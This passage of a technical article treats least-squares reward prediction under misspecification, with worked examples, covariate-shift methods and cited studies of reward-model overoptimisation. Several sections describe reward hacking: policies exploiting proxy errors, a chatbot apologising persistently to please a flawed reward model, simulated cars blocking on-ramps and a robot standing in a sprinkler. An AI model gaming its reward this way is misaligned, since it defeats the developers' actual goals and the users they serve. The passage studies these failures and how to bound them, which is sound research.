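A developer who can choose which inputs get rated can keep the largest leverage small. The average leverage over P is always d, the number of features, because it equals the trace of A⁻¹A, so the largest leverage can't be below d. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some distribution of training inputs, called an *optimal design*, makes the largest leverage exactly d.

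If the training shares are chosen to make the determinant of A as large as possible, no input has a leverage above d. *Sampling projections in the uniform norm* (Krieg, Pozharska and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. Shifting a small share of the data to a single input x changes the determinant at a rate proportional to h(x) − d. If x had a leverage above d, the shift would increase the determinant, which is impossible because the determinant is already at its maximum.

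An exact optimal design may need up to d(d + 1)/2 different inputs. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, use a near-optimal one instead. It has at most 4d log log d + 16 inputs and a largest leverage of at most 2d. Substituting 2d into the bound above gives their result, that least squares on this design errs by at most

ε(1 + √(2d))

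on any input. If the measured rewards are also off by up to β, the bound becomes ε + (ε + β)√(2d).

With 1,000 features, the design needs at most about 7,750 inputs, no matter how many possible inputs there are, and the error is at most 46ε. A learner that picks the input with the highest prediction loses at most twice that, about 91ε, because it may overestimate the input it picks and underestimate the best one.

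That large multiple matters only for individual inputs. The projection's mean squared error under P is at most ε², because g achieves that bound and the projection does at least as well.

Lattimore and colleagues point out that the algorithm has to examine the features of every possible input to find the design. This is feasible for a catalogue of advertisements, but not for all the answers a chatbot could write. A developer could instead choose a design from a large pool of unrated answers, but the guarantee would then cover only that pool.

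### Why the factor of √d is hard to avoid

Lattimore and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no method can find an action within 2ε of the best by querying only a few thousand actions, even if the rewards contain no noise. Their argument adapts earlier work by Du and others.

The number of nearly orthogonal unit vectors that fit in a d-dimensional space grows exponentially with d. We can give each action a different one of these vectors as its features, chosen so that the inner product of any two is at most ε/δ in absolute value. Suppose one action earns δ and all the others earn 0. If the weights are δ times that action's feature vector, the predictor gives that action exactly δ and every other action at most ε in absolute value. So the features can approximate this reward to within ε, whichever action earns δ.

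The approximation is no help in finding that action, though. Every query to another action returns 0, and the learner has to try about half of them on average. The required number of queries is at least

½ exp((d − 1)(ε/δ)²/8).

For d = 1,000 and δ = 2ε, this is about 18 trillion. Accepting a loss of 91ε instead reduces the number to 7,750. These figures are for the worst-case features, and most feature lists in practice have more helpful structure than a set of nearly perpendicular vectors. But the worst case rules out a general guarantee that good features let us find a nearly optimal action efficiently.

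### The Lebesgue constant

Replacing the average of |k(x, z)| by √h(x) made the proof short but the bound looser. A tighter bound uses the projection matrix Π, whose rows contain the values P(z)k(x, z). Take the absolute values in each row, add them up, and let Λ be the largest total. Then for every input,

|r(x) − p(x)| ≤ (1 + Λ)ε.

Λ is the *Lebesgue constant*, the largest factor by which the projection can increase a function's maximum absolute value. *Optimal Lebesgue constants for least squares polynomial approximation on the (hyper)sphere* (Themistoclakis and Van Barel, 2018) defines it this way for polynomials. *Optimal sampling rates for approximating analytic functions from pointwise samples* (2016) proves a bound of the same form for polynomials fitted to any set of points in an interval, with the condition number of the fit in place of Λ.

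In the three-response example, the row of Π for long responses is −0.47, 0.95 and 0.53, so Λ is 1.95. These weights add up to 1 and give an average length of 0.95 × 1 + 0.53 × 2 = 2, so the weighted mixture has the same features as a long response. Li and Jiang describe linear regression as reweighting the data until the features match. If the reward is linear in the features, matching them is enough for a correct prediction. Otherwise the fit is misspecified, and the mixture's reward can be very different from that of a long response, as it is here.

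Training on a narrow range makes Λ large. In the earlier example of a line through the average rewards of 100-word and 101-word answers, the prediction for a 200-word answer is 100 times the 101-word average minus 99 times the 100-word average, so Λ is 100 + 99 = 199 for answers of 100 to 200 words.

The table compares five training mixes for the three-response example. The last column is (1 + Λ)ε with ε = 0.5.

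| Short, medium, long | Largest leverage | Lebesgue constant | Largest actual error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 5.26 | 1.95 | 0.95 | 1.47 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 10 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 2.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| ¼, ½, ¼ | 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| ½, 0, ½ | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The optimal design, in the last row, is half short and half long responses. It has the smallest leverage, Lebesgue constant and error bound, but its actual error is twice that of the mix (¼, ½, ¼). The predictor is trained only on short and long responses, which both have reward 0, so it predicts 0 for every length and is wrong by 1 on medium responses.

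No other method could guarantee a smaller error from the same data. If short and long responses both earn 0, a medium response might earn 1 or −1, since either way all three rewards lie within 0.5 of some straight line. Lattimore and colleagues prove a version of this limit for any features and any number of queries.

The optimal design has an advantage when responses of the same length can earn different rewards. Suppose the short, medium and long responses in training earn 0, 1 and 1, but a second kind of long response, absent from training, earns 0. The flat line at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every reward. Under the mix (¼, ½, ¼), the predictor gives long responses 1.25, so its error on the second kind is 1.25. Under the optimal design, both the prediction and the error are 1.00. The error is smaller because the optimal design minimises a bound that holds for every reward within ε of the span,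 including on inputs outside the training data. If all responses of the same length earn the same reward, (¼, ½, ¼) does at least as well as any other mix, whatever the rewards.

Designs of this kind also do well for polynomials. *Gradient Descent-based D-optimal Design for the Least-Squares Polynomial Approximation* (2018) compares them with Latin hypercube sampling and Sobol sequences, two standard ways of spreading points over a range. As the number of points and the degree of the polynomial rise together, the Lebesgue constant grows much more slowly with these designs than with either alternative, and at about the same rate as with Chebyshev points, a classical near-optimal choice for polynomials.

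More training inputs don't remove the factor of √d in general. Krieg and colleagues prove that for any span of dimension d, some set of only 2d equally weighted points lets least squares come within a constant times √d of the best possible maximum error. Their constant is 60, so the bound describes how the error grows with d and isn't a practical estimate. They also show that no smaller power of d is possible for all spans, even if the number of points grows like d² or d¹⁰. With exactly d points the factor can be as large as d, so going from d to 2d points can reduce it substantially. An earlier theorem by Kashin, Konyagin and Temlyakov reduces the factor to a constant, but it uses 9^d points.

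### A mix that suits the reward

Under the mix (¼, ½, ¼), least squares finds a line with the smallest possible maximum error, 0.5. This mix is also the hardest to fit, because the best line's mean squared error is 0.25, the largest for any mix. A game explains why the same mix has both properties. One player picks a line to make the mean squared error small, and an opponent picks the mix to make it large. The opponent's best choice is the mix that is hardest to fit, and the best reply to it is the line with the smallest maximum error. The same holds for other features and any finite set of inputs, so there is always a mix under which least squares can attain the smallest possible maximum error.

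Finding that mix requires information about the rewards as well as the features. One way is to multiply each input's share by its absolute residual, rescale the products to add up to 1, and train again. In the example, the products are 0.095, 0.189 and 0.095, which rescale to exactly ¼, ½ and ¼. With more inputs or features, one step is rarely enough, but the developer can repeat it.

The procedure needs the average reward for each input. If it used the errors on individual ratings, it would give extra weight to the responses with the noisiest raters. When every input is a different text with one rating, that average isn't available.

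### Importance weighting

If the developer knows which inputs the predictor will meet, the training data can imitate them. *Importance weighting* multiplies each training example's squared error by

u(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

The average of u(x)(r − f)² over P equals the average of (r − f)² over Q, because P(x) cancels. The fitted weights therefore converge to w_Q, the fixed point that training on Q would have produced.

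Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that for a misspecified model this ratio is the best choice of weights in large samples. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, extended the result to kernel ridge regression, which can fit much more flexible functions. That method converges to the projection under the training distribution without weights, and to the projection under the test distribution with them. Neither projection equals the true function unless the model can represent that function.

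When Q is (0.10, 0.45, 0.45), the example weights are 0.22 for short responses, 1 for medium and 4.5 for long. Reweighting changes the predictions from 0.21, 0.58 and 0.95 to 0.95, 0.58 and 0.21, and reduces the mean squared error under Q from 0.49 to 0.19, the same error that the original predictor had under P. The largest individual error is still 0.95, but it is now on short responses, which are less common under Q than long ones.

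Weighting also makes the fit depend on fewer examples. A weighted average of equally noisy ratings is about as noisy as an unweighted average of

(Σu)²/Σu²

ratings. This is the *effective sample size*. In the example it is 40% of the actual number, so 1,000 weighted examples are worth about 400. The 100 long responses carry 45% of the total weight. Large weights affect the delta rule as well. At α = 0.1, a weighted update on a long response multiplies its error by 1 − 0.1 × 4.5 × 5 = −1.25, so the prediction ends up further from the reward than before, on the other side. The step size has to be smaller.

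The usual compromise is to cap the weights. Capping them at 2 raises the effective sample size to about 64% and gives a limiting error under Q of 0.21, only slightly worse than with the exact weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a well-chosen cap can speed up convergence. Lam, Li and Prusty (2019), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, note that reweighting has high variance when the two distributions differ greatly and the estimated weights are poor. They first fit a flexible regression and then reweight only its remaining errors, and they prove that this combination matches or beats the best known rates for either method alone.

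If the problem is realisable, importance weighting only adds noise, because every mix that determines the weights has the same fixed point. Suppose short, medium and long responses earned 0, 1 and 2, and all ratings had noise variance σ². The expected excess error on Q would be about 3.15σ²/n without weighting and 4.72σ²/n with it. In the misspecified example, weighting is worthwhile because, with 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, it removes 0.30 of the error, while sampling adds less than 0.002 to the weighted predictor's error.

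Knowing Q can help even in the realisable case, though not by reweighting examples. Lei and colleagues start from the ordinary least-squares coefficients and shrink them most in directions that matter little for the target inputs. Ridge regression shrinks them most in directions in which the training inputs vary little, even if those directions matter for the target inputs. Under some conditions on the two distributions, the worst-case error of their method is within 25% of the best that any method could achieve. They also give an example in which even the best-tuned ridge regression is worse by a factor that grows like d^(1/4). Their method needs inputs from the target distribution, but no ratings of them.

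Gogolashvili and colleagues suggest that flexible models often seem not to need weighting because they are nearly realisable. They cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting affected a neural network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the two classes in its training data.

Reweighting the training data can't correct errors on inputs that never occur in training, or errors caused by a change that the features don't record, such as padding. The reweighting tests for misspecification have the same two limits.

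### Regression that doesn't need to know Q

A developer may not know in advance which inputs will become common. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) consider every Q under which no input is more than C times as frequent as in training. They again assume that some available predictor is within ε of the truth everywhere, so its mean squared error is at most ε² under every Q. For least squares, the density-ratio bound guarantees only a mean squared error of at most Cε², even with unlimited data, and they prove that this bound can't be improved in general.

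The construction has only two predictors. With ε = 0.1 and C = 25, the first is wrong by 0.1 on every input. The second is right on 96% of the training inputs and wrong by slightly less than 0.5 on the other 4%. Under P, the first has a mean squared error of 0.01 and the second is slightly below that, since 0.04 × 0.5² is also 0.01. Least squares therefore selects the second. If Q consists entirely of the 4% where the second predictor is wrong, its mean squared error rises to almost 0.25, nearly 25 times that of the first.

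Amortila and colleagues call this *misspecification amplification*. Their alternative, *disagreement-based regression*, compares predictors in pairs, counting squared errors only on inputs where the two predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. It then chooses the predictor that does best in its worst comparison.

In the two-predictor example with τ = 3ε = 0.3, the predictions differ by only 0.1 on the common inputs, so the comparison excludes those inputs, and the second predictor's many small advantages there no longer count. On the other 4%, the predictions differ by almost 0.4 or more and the first predictor is much more accurate, so it wins the comparison.

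With this threshold and unlimited data, the chosen predictor has a mean squared error of at most 17ε² under every permitted Q. On nearly all inputs, the prediction is within τ + ε = 4ε of the truth, which contributes at most 16ε². The remaining ε² comes from the comparison with the good predictor. C no longer affects the limit, although a larger C still requires more data to approach it.

The guarantee improves on the one for least squares only when C is above 17. In the three-response example, 17ε² is 4.25, while least squares has a squared error of 0.90 even if Q contains only long responses. Amortila and colleagues can reduce the 17 to 10, but convergence is then slower. Their proof also covers only a finite list of predictors, whereas a feature span contains infinitely many.

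The larger obstacle is computational. The threshold makes the objective jump as the weights change, and Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear tractable in its current form. They also replace least squares with this method in two reinforcement-learning algorithms and prove that, under certain assumptions, it avoids amplification there too. Other standard methods that don't require knowing Q, including ones that average several predictors or minimise the largest training error, either amplify misspecification to some degree or fail in another way.

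*Robust optimisation* is a compromise in which the developer lists the distributions that might occur and minimises the worst average error over the list. In the three-response example, a list of every possible mix gives the flat line at 0.5. A long list requires much more data, but shortening it removes protection against the mixes the developer leaves out.

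## What happens when a policy is optimised against the predictor

So far the mix of inputs has changed for reasons unrelated to the predictor, but optimisation shifts it towards inputs with high predictions. Suppose that a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each response, initially produces the training distribution P, and that someone then optimises the policy against a fixed predictor p(x).

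To vary the strength of the optimisation, we can multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows with its prediction:

π_t(x) = P(x) exp(t p(x)) / Z(t),

where Z(t) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At t = 0 the policy is P, and as t grows it concentrates on the responses with the highest prediction. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that this *exponential tilt* is the exact solution to the usual objective in language-model training, which is the average prediction minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is 1/t times the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(x)/P(x)) over the policy's own responses.

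### The first-order equality

Let E_t[·] be the average over π_t. The logarithm of π_t(x) changes with t at the rate p(x) − E_t[p], so for any function g,

d/dt E_t[g] = E_t[g (p − E_t[p])] = Cov_t(g, p).

Setting g = p shows that predicted reward rises at the rate Var_t(p). Setting g = r gives the rate for true reward, and since r = p + e, this is

Cov_t(r, p) = Var_t(p) + Cov_t(e, p).

At t = 0 the averages are over P, so the residual is uncorrelated with every function in the feature span, including p, provided the features include a constant. The last term is then zero, and true reward initially rises at the same rate as predicted reward. In the three-response example, that rate is 0.058.

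Reinforcement-learning researchers know a more general version. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, using a learned "critic" to estimate how good each action is. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) credits Konda and Tsitsiklis (2000) and Sutton and colleagues (2000) with proving that a critic that meets two conditions causes no error in the gradient, even if its estimates are wrong. First, its features must match how the policy's log-probabilities respond to the policy's parameters. Second, it must be a least-squares projection weighted by the policy's own distribution, as *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) sets out. The reward predictor meets the second condition only at t = 0, because after that the policy's distribution is no longer P.

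### Why the equality can fail within a single prompt

The proof assumes the policy can shift probability between any two inputs. A chatbot can't do this, because each input is a question paired with an answer, and the chatbot controls only the answer.

Suppose a chatbot answers an easy question and a hard one. Answers to the easy question have length 0 or 1 and earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. Answers to the hard question have length 2 or 3 and earn 0.1 and 0.2. All four cases are equally common in the training data. The longer answer is better for both questions, but hard questions get longer answers and lower rewards, so the least-squares line slopes downwards by 0.26 per unit of length. If the chatbot switches to the shorter answer every time, predicted reward rises from 0.50 to 0.63 and true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.45. True reward starts falling as soon as the chatbot begins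 to favour shorter answers. The predictor would be right that shorter answers earn more if the chatbot could shorten them by swapping hard questions for easy ones.

The remedy is to measure each feature relative to its average for the same question. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this as the condition that the critic's features must average zero in each state. With length measured this way, the slope in the example is +0.1, which is correct for both questions.

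Even then, the equality holds only on average over questions. If a longer answer raises the reward by 0.3 on one question and lowers it by 0.1 on another, the predictor fits the average slope, 0.1. Optimisation then lengthens the answers to both questions, which makes the answers to the second worse.

### True reward rises and then falls

Now return to short, medium and long responses to a single question, with predictions of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.95:

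| t | Short | Medium | Long | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 4.1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Early on, the tilt mostly replaces short responses with medium and long ones, and the extra medium responses raise true reward. Later, few short responses are left, and long responses replace medium ones.

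True reward peaks at t = 2.04, when Cov_t(r, p) is zero. At that point short and long responses are equally common, so the line that best fits the policy's own responses is flat. After that the best line slopes downwards, but the policy is still being optimised against the old upward slope. By t = 4.1 the shares of short and long responses have swapped, and a new fit would have a slope of −0.37. True reward is back where it started, while predicted reward has risen by 0.26.

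*Best-of-n sampling* is another common way to optimise against a predictor. It draws n responses from P and keeps the one with the highest prediction. In the example, it chooses a medium response when the sample has at least one medium response and no long ones, so true reward is 0.9ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ. This peaks at 0.64 with three samples, well above the tilt's peak, because for the same increase in long responses, best-of-n removes more of the short ones. True reward falls to 0.43 with eight samples, which is below the starting value, and to about 0.005 with 50.

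A rise followed by a fall is one of four possibilities that Khalaf and colleagues list. The others are steady improvement, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. Which one occurs depends on whether true reward increases or decreases with the prediction at the low and high ends of the prediction's range. Their theorem that true reward can change direction at most once is too broad, because it is stated for any bounded true reward. If four lengths have true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and each is far rarer than the one before, strengthening the tilt can make each length dominant in turn, so true reward rises, falls and rises again. The four-way classification does hold when true reward has a single peak or trough as a function of the prediction, as in the three-response example.

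Optimising a policy against an inaccurate predictor does not always lower true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a predictor that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n can't lower expected true reward, however large n is.

### A guarantee from the size of the residual

The size of the residual and the policy's distance from P limit how much true reward can fall short of predicted reward. For any policy π that produces only responses found in training, the true gain minus the predicted gain is E_π[e], because the residual averages zero under P. Rewriting this as an average over P gives

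E_π[e] = E_P[(π/P − 1) e].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. The mean square of π/P − 1 under P is the *χ² divergence* of π from P, so

true gain ≥ predicted gain − √(E_P[e²]) √χ².

In the example, the residual's root-mean-square size is 0.435. A fully optimised policy gives only long responses, which make up 10% of the training distribution, so χ² is 1/0.10 − 1 = 9. The predicted gain is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, and the guaranteed minimum gain is 0.50 − 0.435 × √9 = −0.81. The actual change is −0.45.

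The bound limits losses but often can't confirm a gain. By the same inequality, the predicted gain is at most sd(p)√χ², so the bound's right-hand side can be positive only if sd(p) exceeds the size of the residual. This requires the predictor to explain more than half the variance of expected reward. In the example it explains 23%, so the bound can't confirm any gain, including the real gain of 0.06 at t = 2.

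*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a similar result for reward models of any form. On the policy's responses, the gap between average predicted and true reward is at most √(1 + χ²) times the model's root-mean-square error in training. The paper also bounds this factor by the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses.

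For chatbots these factors can be very large. Like the density-ratio bound, both guarantees weaken as the policy favours responses that are rarer under P, and neither holds if the policy gives responses that P never produces.

### Bounds based on correlation

The projection correlates with expected reward at √R², or 0.48 in the example. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan prove a guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* that applies to any proxy with a known positive correlation ρ under the base policy, whether or not it is a projection:

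true gain / sd(r) ≥ (1/ρ) (predicted gain / sd(p) − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)).

*Reward hacking* here means optimisation that leaves true reward below the base policy's level. The three-response predictor is hackable, since full optimisation lowers true reward from 0.45 to 0.

Both bounds apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to a remainder term. In the residual bound, the remainder is what is left of true reward after subtracting the prediction, and it is uncorrelated with the prediction. In the correlation bound, it is what is left of the prediction after subtracting a multiple of true reward, and it is uncorrelated with true reward. For the projection, the correlation bound can confirm small gains at any positive correlation. In the example, it confirms about half of the initial gain.

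*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a 2026 follow-up by Liu, Sun and Zheng, gives a tighter bound. It leaves out the part of the policy's distance from P that lies in the direction of the prediction p, where the residual has no effect because it is uncorrelated with p. For a projection, the new bound is the residual bound with χ² replaced by χ² − (predicted gain)²/Var(p).

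| Policy | Actual change | Residual bound | *Correlated Proxies* | *Robust Optimization* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt at t = 2 | +0.06 | −0.11 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Tilt at t = 4.1 | 0.00 | −0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Only long responses | −0.45 | −0.81 | −0.58 | −0.45 |

The last column is exact because the example has only three responses. Only two reward functions fit the prediction and the true reward's mean, spread and correlation with the prediction. The true function gives the responses 0, 1 and 0, and the other reverses the sign of each residual, giving 0.42, 0.16 and 1.89. With more kinds of response, many more reward functions would fit, and the bound would usually fall below the actual change.

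### Penalties on distance from the base policy

The correlation bound suggests maximising predicted reward minus a multiple of √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with KL penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy uses average speed in place of total commute time. Autonomous cars optimised for it block motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while other drivers wait indefinitely. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political damage restrictions cause. In a simulator of diabetes patients, it favours cheap insulin treatment over health. In a simple grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler from which every plant looks watered. In the fifth environment, the proxy is a small reward model used to train a chatbot, and a larger reward model stands in for the true reward.

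They also varied what the penalty measures. The usual penalty in language-model training compares the actions the two policies choose in each situation. The alternative compares their *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches a situation and takes each action there. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in actions, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

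The table gives median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
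| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the base policy. For glucose, penalising occupancy instead of actions made far more difference than switching from KL to χ². For the chatbot, χ² beat KL by only 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on situations but not actions scored −10.24, better than any χ² variant. Training directly on the true reward scored −2.65 there, so no penalty achieved most of the possible improvement.

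The argument for using χ² is that it penalises rare responses much more heavily than KL does. If a policy always gives the same response, and that response has probability 0.10 under P, the policy's KL divergence from P is 2.3 and its χ² divergence is 9. If the response's probability under P is one in a million, KL rises only to 13.8, while χ² rises to about a million.

Liu and colleagues object that developers can't choose the penalty strength by true reward in practice, because if they could measure true reward, they wouldn't need a proxy. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained the network that estimates χ² too little, so the policy still visited situations that the base policy never reached. Training the network more reduced these visits and improved worst-case results.

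Their own method chooses the policy that earns the most true reward under the worst reward function with the assumed correlation. In the three-response example, this policy gives 69% medium and 31% long responses and earns 0.69 under either of the two possible reward functions, compared with the tilt's best of 0.51. However, a developer would need to know the correct correlation to find this policy.

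In their experiments on the same five environments, the method improved worst-case reward over the χ² method and stayed competitive on true reward. They chose the assumed correlation separately for each environment, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, by looking for the best worst-case result. The worst case itself depends on the assumed correlation, so this doesn't show that the choice was right, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell which worst case is meaningful. A second version assumes that true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the worst-case reward used only those features, but did worse when true reward included features it had not seen in training.

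### Measurements with language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to carefully measure the rise and fall in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and used most of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

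If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score fitted two simple curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. In the three-response example, true reward also starts out roughly proportional to d, with a slope of 0.34, because the gain and d are both proportional to t when t is small.

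Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. A KL penalty, like early stopping, limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

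They also ruled out one simple explanation for the fall, that the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. In that case, selecting for high proxy scores also selects for noise, so the true reward rises less than the proxy suggests, but it keeps rising. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that is especially large and positive among the highest-scoring responses, as with long responses in the example. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes such a case, in which a trained reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed.

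Later work found the same pattern in "direct alignment" methods, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

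Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 responses, leaving the rest correct. With about 50 or more samples, a softer version of best-of-n, which chooses at random but favours high scores, earned about 10% more true reward than always taking the top score. Tuning the softer version required some true-reward scores, which a developer might get from a more expensive model.

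Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far the policy should move for a given amount of comparison data. In their theoretical model each response's reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and q the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, no method can gain more than

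σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}).

Beyond a KL divergence of about log(qM), the data can't support further improvement. One test of the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain followed √log M with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but did significantly worse for the two larger proxies when the labels contained no noise. Over this range √log M grows by only 40%, so the benefit of extra data diminishes quickly. A misspecified linear predictor instead reaches a limit. Even with unlimited data, the tilt in the three-response example peaks at 0.51.

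Rewards based on written criteria can produce the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a separate, harder medical test around step 240. By step 600, its score on that test had fallen, while its score on the training criteria had kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the separate score fell 22 points from its peak.

Sometimes measured accuracy does not rise even initially. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a hand-built reward for legal reasoning rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, and the answers had grown by 86 words on average. The first-order equality is not guaranteed here because nobody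 fitted this reward to accuracy by least squares, so its errors can be correlated with its scores from the start.

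## What happens when the predictor's choices decide its next training data

The previous section covered a single round of optimisation against a fixed predictor, but many systems keep learning afterwards. An advertising system trains on clicks on the ads it chose to show, and a chatbot developer may collect new ratings of the latest model's answers. The training distribution then depends on the predictor's weights, so training no longer has a single projection to converge to.

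Let A(w) and b(w) be the averages A and b over the inputs that a policy based on the weights w generates. The weights are *self-consistent* if

A(w)w = b(w),

which means that the predictor is the projection of the expected reward under the data its own choices produce. At a self-consistent point, refitting returns the same weights and the delta rule's average update is zero.

In a realisable problem, the correct weights fit every mix of inputs, so they are always self-consistent. A misspecified problem can have one set of self-consistent weights, several or none, and even when such weights exist, training doesn't always reach them.

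### Refitting on the latest batch

Suppose that 90% of the time the three-response chatbot gives the response with the highest predicted reward, and otherwise it picks one of the three lengths at random. This rule is called ε-greedy, where ε is the share of random choices. After each large batch of responses, the developer discards the old data and refits the predictor on the new batch.

| Training batch (short, medium, long) | Predictions | Next favourite |
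|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.95 | Long |
| 0.03, 0.03, 0.93 | 0.40, 0.21, 0.01 | Short |
| 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.21, 0.40 | Long |

The third batch leads back to the second, so the chatbot alternates between long and short responses forever. It never favours medium ones, because a sloping line is always highest at one end.

As exploration decreases, the predictions after a batch of long responses approach 0.4 for short responses, 0.2 for medium and 0 for long. The long responses fix the fitted line's value at 0 for length 2, and the few random short and medium responses determine its slope. The line through that point with the smallest squared error on equal numbers of short and medium responses has a slope of −1/5.

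The average reward falls from 0.45 in the original data to 0.03 in every later batch. Meanwhile, the predictor's mean squared error improves from 0.19 to 0.03 because nearly all its data now come from one length, whose reward it predicts almost perfectly. A developer who monitored only prediction error would think retraining was working.

### Refitting on all the data

Now suppose the developer keeps the original 1,000 responses and adds each new batch of 1,000 to them. The slope is positive when the pooled data contain more short responses than long ones, and negative when they contain fewer. A positive slope makes the chatbot produce long responses, which soon outnumber the short ones and make the slope negative. The difference between the two counts stays bounded while the total grows, so the slope shrinks towards 0. It is −0.10 after one new batch, 0.02 after two and 0.002 after ten.

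The weights therefore converge, but the chatbot still favours whichever end of the line is very slightly higher. It favours short and long responses equally often, and neither earns any reward. All three predictions approach 0.03, the average reward that random medium responses provide.

The delta rule behaves similarly if it updates after every response with shrinking steps. A positive slope produces long responses that push the slope down, and a negative slope produces short ones that push it up, so the weights end up at the boundary between the two policies. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) calls such a point a "sliding mode" attractor. Ordinary differential equations can't describe it, because the average update jumps at the boundary and is not zero on either side. Gopalan and Thoppe instead allow the update at the boundary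 to be any weighted average of the updates on the two sides. In the example, equal weights give an update of zero.

Their analysis addresses a question that Richard Sutton posed in 1999 about why value-learning methods with linear features "chatter" without converging or diverging. In one experiment with two situations and two actions, some weights represented the optimal values exactly, but three runs from the same starting weights ended differently. One found the best policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one oscillated between two worse policies. The features didn't guarantee the best policy because the target in value learning, unlike the target in reward prediction, also depends on the current weights and policy.

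### One feature and four outcomes

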